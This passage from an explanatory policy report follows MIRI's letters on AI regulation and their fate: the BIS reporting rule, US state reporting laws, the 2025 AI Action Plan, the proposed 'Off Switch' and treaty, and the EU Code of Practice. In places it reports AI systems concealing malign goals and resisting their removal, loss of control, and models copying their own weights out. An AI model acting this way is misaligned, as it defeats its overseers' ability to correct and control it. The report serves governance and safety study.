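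Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Defense Production Act is an emergency law that the government shouldn't use in peacetime for matters with no direct link to defence production. Bullock considered this a reasonable objection to the policy but a weak legal argument. The act defines national defence broadly enough to include critical infrastructure and energy, and presidents of both parties had used it for purposes such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000–2001. However, earlier surveys under the act were mostly one-off studies of an industry, whereas this one would have had no end date.

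OpenAI asked BIS to collect only standardised information relevant to national security. According to Bullock, none of the leading AI companies that commented opposed compulsory reporting in principle. He expected BIS to adopt an amended version of the rule soon unless the next administration scrapped it.

### What became of the rule

BIS never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and DLA Piper (2025) reported that he also intended to review all of Biden's AI guidance. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but BIS could in principle have continued under the Defense Production Act itself.

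In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposed rule at the "Final Rule Stage" of the agency's spring agenda. That is weak evidence that anyone was working on it, since the agenda included many other inherited rules. A 2026 summary of the Commerce Department's agenda by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg doesn't mention the rule, even among those withdrawn, but it covers only regulations that affect international trade. There is no known formal withdrawal. Without a final rule, BIS never had to publish responses to the comments from MIRI and others.

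### State reporting laws in December 2026

States have since created their own reporting duties, though as of December 2026 only California's law is in force. Nothing suggests that MIRI's letter to BIS influenced these laws.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for covered developers: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. According to Brookings, developers have 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public.

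The risk assessments come closest to the information MIRI wanted about models inside companies. They cover the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models. They are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. The law firm ZwillGen explains that only large developers have to send them, whereas all frontier developers must report incidents. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, exempts both kinds of report from California's public records law.

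New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, despite what Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe as the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. Developers will have to disclose their safety practices and report significant incidents, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits. The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives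 the same date for large developers' safety frameworks, while DLA Piper mentions a delay only for the audits. According to Latham & Watkins, penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The state laws mainly require developers to explain how they manage risk and to report when something goes wrong. Under the proposed rule, BIS would have learned about large training runs up to six months before they began, and about the computing clusters used for them. California's four main duties don't require developers to report either. Developers there must describe how they would respond to an incident, but they don't have to say who can switch off a model or how long that would take.

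## 2025: the US AI Action Plan and the EU Code of Practice

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 and, three days later, signed an order giving his administration 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. MIRI responded to the call for ideas with a letter about the risk of human extinction. The plan, released in July 2025, overlaps with the letter on government expertise and chip exports but conflicts with it on China and open models.

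### The request and MIRI's answer

On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published a request for information, asking how to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. NITRD's official archive contains 10,068 responses.

Respondents who wanted new restrictions had to make their case to a US government that was looking for existing ones to remove. Some chose their words accordingly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Action Plan Responses*, OpenAI's response avoided the term "AI safety" altogether, although the company had often spoken publicly about the subject.

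MIRI was more direct than Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the submissions in *More on Various AI Action Plans* (2025) and wrote that Anthropic was "strategically biting their tongue" and that MIRI was "politely not doing that".

MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, dated 14 March, is publicly known from a one-paragraph summary on the team's website, though the full letter may be in the government's archive. According to the summary, MIRI warned that AI poses existential risks and discussed expanding the government's capacity to deal with AI, maintaining US technological leadership, coordinating with China, and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI also lists export controls and research into ways for countries to verify that others are keeping an AI agreement. The summary doesn't define dangerous AI or explain what the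 US and China would agree on.

The team asked for both American leadership and coordination with China, and its research agenda, published less than two months later, suggests how the two might fit together. Barnett and Scher argued that a pause becomes harder to coordinate as more actors become able to develop frontier AI. Export controls could keep that number small, and a country in the lead has more to offer in a negotiation. But the agenda also lists racing between countries among the factors that worsen every major risk, and China may see an American effort to stay ahead as a reason to race.

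### Do the requests make sense without extinction risk?

MIRI told the White House that its recommendations would strengthen US governance of AI "regardless of one's assessment of extinction risk".

MIRI claims that the ordinary benefits of its proposed measures, such as fewer cyberattacks, outweigh their costs, so even someone who sees no chance that AI threatens human survival should support them. The more probable that threat is, the greater the measures' expected value.

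This is easiest to accept for government capacity, because officials who can test a model and understand the results help the government buy software, catch foreign spies and prepare for attacks. Employing them also costs little compared with what companies spend on AI.

The claim is weaker for limits on the spread of AI. A person who dismisses extinction may still worry about biological weapons and want to keep a few models out of public hands. But the more models the limits cover, the more they burden researchers and small companies, and at some point only a high p can justify them. Coordination with China depends instead on whether China would comply. Someone who expects it to cheat could think that b is negative, because American companies would slow down and Chinese ones wouldn't.

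MIRI also argued that its measures would give policymakers "flexible options". This argument supports capacity that the government can leave unused better than it supports restrictions that apply from the first day.

### What others asked for

Other organizations made several of the same requests as MIRI. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), from IAPS, a nonpartisan policy institute, focused on building trust in American AI, denying advantages to adversaries and preparing for change. Mowshowitz reported that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted better enforcement of export controls and a government able to evaluate American and foreign models. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and more resources for BIS.

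Like MIRI, the evaluation group METR raised misalignment. In its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), METR wrote that AI systems could plausibly end up with "unintended and/or malign goals", conceal them and resist attempts to remove them. It wanted the government to help leading developers improve their security and internal controls, and to lead work on narrow formal standards for how and when developers should test their models.

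Van Beek (2025), writing for the Future of Life Institute, went further than anything in MIRI's summary by asking for a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI. He put both under the heading of protecting "the presidency from power loss", which was probably a more persuasive argument for this White House than a warning about humanity. *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) came from ControlAI, another group that wants to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human experts at all cognitive tasks.

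Alliance for the Future took the opposing view that the country should go faster. Its *Response to a NSF/OSTP Request for Information* (2025) called for "permissionless" development, in which companies don't need approval before building something. The group compared AI to earlier inventions that transformed society, including agriculture, printing and the steam engine. People learned to use those inventions largely by trying things and fixing what went wrong. The comparison works for AI if society can recover from its early failures, and MIRI argues that it may not be able to.

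OpenAI and Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

### The plan of July 2025

The administration published the plan on 23 July. This comparison uses an unofficial copy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute.

| MIRI's letter | Action Plan |
|---|---|
| Warning of extinction | Absent; the security risks include cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
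| More government capacity | CAISI to evaluate frontier models; agencies to recruit AI researchers and prepare for AI incidents |
| US technological leadership | The main aim, to be achieved through deregulation, data centres and energy |
| Export controls | Stronger enforcement and new controls on parts of chip-making machines |
| Research into verification | Location checks on chips, but to catch smuggling, not to support an agreement |
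| Coordination with China | Efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies |
| Limits on the spread of dangerous AI | Support for open models, alongside help for companies against theft |

The clearest conflict is over open models. The administration wrote that the decision to release a model openly or keep it closed is "fundamentally up to the developer". It told NTIA to encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, NTIA had recommended monitoring such models for risks and preparing to act. The plan includes a test programme that could detect a dangerous model, but no power to stop its developer from publishing the weights.

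The administration came close to MIRI's view of how little anyone understands AI. The plan acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a given output, and it assigns research on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings) and control to the Pentagon's research agency. But the research is meant to make AI reliable enough for defence and other high-stakes uses. MIRI worries that developers may lose control of a system they don't understand, and research can help prevent that only if it succeeds before such a system exists. An opinion piece, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2025), called the research "commendable as far as it goes" but objected that the plan ignored the race towards more intelligent systems.

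The plan would also have the Defense Department arrange priority access to cloud companies' computers for a national emergency, so that it could use more AI in a major conflict. MIRI had a different kind of emergency in mind when it asked BIS about shutting down clusters.

The matches are not evidence that MIRI's letter had any effect. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation counted export controls, incident response, research on control and model evaluation among its own proposals that made it into the plan (MacKenzie, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*). The security think tank IST was likewise "heartened" to see its issues reflected in the administration's orders (IST, 2025). Officials also had their own reasons to want better tests and less chip smuggling.

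Coordination with China later gained some support outside MIRI's circle. In 2026, the Institute for Progress urged the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

### An eighth letter, on chip exports

MIRI wrote to BIS again on 14 May 2025 about the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued this rule in its last days to sort countries into tiers and limit how many advanced chips most of them could buy. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) supported the general approach and suggested changes to the chip allocations and to how the rule treated open-weight models. It also discussed the role of a coordinated pause on dangerous AI development.

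The letter was unlikely to save the rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that month that the administration seemed to be planning to repeal it in full, and BIS announced the repeal on 13 May, the day before MIRI's letter. But MIRI's comments were about export policy in general, so officials could still use them when writing a replacement.

### The Off Switch

The submissions covered the capacity to halt AI through questions to companies and red lines. The team's 2025 research describes a global version of this capacity. Barnett and Scher call it an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects everywhere if they decided to. Using it to impose a lasting moratorium is a separate step, which they call the "Halt". Their agenda covers three uses: responding to an emergency such as a rogue AI system, a short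 pause, and a moratorium that could last decades.

Barnett and Scher compared this with three other futures. In the US National Project, the government races to build superintelligence and uses it to gain control over AI worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep AI weak by threatening to attack each other's projects. The authors rated how much of each major risk the four scenarios involve:

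| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The team's preferred option does no better than Light-Touch on the risk of "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

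Barnett and Scher based the ratings on judgement, and they mostly rated each scenario as if it had already come about. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the Halt, but this difficulty doesn't affect its risk ratings. A full comparison would include what happens if countries attempt a halt and fail, perhaps after several have moved their research into secret laboratories.

The Off Switch alone is easier to argue for than the Halt. A government could want to be able to stop a terrorist group's AI project without believing that all frontier development must stop. The team doesn't expect consensus on a Halt now, and mainly asks governments to preserve the option.

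### What it would take

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures and rates how ready each one is. It rates fifteen as high, meaning that no technical hurdle remains. These include tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and verifiably closing chip factories. Twelve need significant work. The other eight are rated low because they lack working prototypes or important details remain unsettled. They include chips that enforce limits on their own use and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes.

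A highly rated measure can still be hard to carry out. Governments know how to close a chip factory, for example, but doing so would be extraordinarily expensive. Most of the plans examined also rely on some measures rated low.

One plan is a worldwide stop to the production of new AI chips. It would need to cover only a few dozen advanced factories, which rival countries could monitor by satellite or through their electricity use. The stop would work better the earlier it came. Under a forecast cited in the paper, AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years, or about 3.2 times a year, so waiting one year would leave roughly three times as much computing power in the world.

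In another plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", leaders act only after AI has caused serious harm. By then, limits on training might not be enough, and governments might also have to control the use of existing models and possibly some personal computers.

In November 2025 the team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe AI. Verification is central to the design because the parties wouldn't trust one another. Scher and colleagues thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but they acknowledged that the political will didn't exist and that new AI development methods could weaken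 it.

### The objection about state power

The treaty has to restrict research because better algorithms would otherwise make any fixed limit on training compute less effective. MIRI had told BIS that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. In December 2025, a post on the MIRI team's blog argued that the compute needed to catch up with an existing capability might fall much faster, by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, a capability that first took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^24 a year later.

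To stop research, however, governments have to watch people as well as machines. Barnett and colleagues list possible measures that include tracking key researchers' location and affiliation and monitoring their computers. This raises probably the most serious objection to a halt, which is that a system strong enough to stop AI development everywhere would give governments dangerous powers, perhaps for decades.

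Barnett and colleagues accept part of this, calling their measures a "significant expansion of international governmental authority". But they reply that targeted oversight now could reduce later intrusion, because governments will need "much more invasive measures" if they wait until dangerous AI is in use. Barnett and Scher add that careful design and joint enforcement by several countries can reduce the risk of authoritarian abuse.

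The first reply should persuade people who expect governments to step in eventually. It won't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary and that governments should never step in. Joint enforcement would help if one country tried to turn the system against the others, but it wouldn't protect citizens if all the members were willing to spy on their own researchers. The "Mid" rating for lock-in seems fair, and whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how likely one thinks extinction is without a halt.

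The other common objection is that countries would cheat. MIRI published separate posts in November 2025 on covert projects inside member countries and on countries that refuse to join, and compared the coalition to a defensive military alliance.

### The EU Code of Practice

While the White House was consulting on how to remove rules, the EU was finishing its Code of Practice. Independent chairs published the first draft in November 2024, a second in December and a third in March 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, about two months after the date set in the AI Act. The Center for AI Safety's *EU Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* described the Act as the world's most significant law regulating AI.

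It is unclear whether MIRI's team took part in the EU Code of Practice process. The team's list of its work includes no EU submission. This is only weak evidence that the team stayed out, because participants could fill in a survey or attend a meeting without publishing anything. No published submission has been found, so the team's views on the drafts are unknown.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any trained with more than 10^25 operations. Loss of control is one of four risks these developers must always assess, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code therefore treats loss of control as a separate risk, which MIRI had tried and failed to get NIST to do.

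The chapter's main commitments on the subjects of MIRI's American letters are these:

- **Stopping:** A developer goes ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them first, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- **Reporting:** The developer sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the time of release. It reports serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out, it has five days.
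- **Outside assessment:** Independent evaluators test the model as well as the developer. The developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The rule on stopping is firmer than anything in the NIST drafts, but the developer still writes and applies the criteria for acceptable risk. MIRI had objected to the same arrangement in the American misuse guidance. The exception for developers who can't find an evaluator may also matter in practice, since few organisations can test a frontier model.

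Anthropic said in July 2025 that it would sign the voluntary Code, as Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* noted. OpenAI and Google signed too, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and show compliance another way.

Those requirements have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the requirements only from 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but only in the European market, so a developer could lose its customers there and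 continue training the model in another country.
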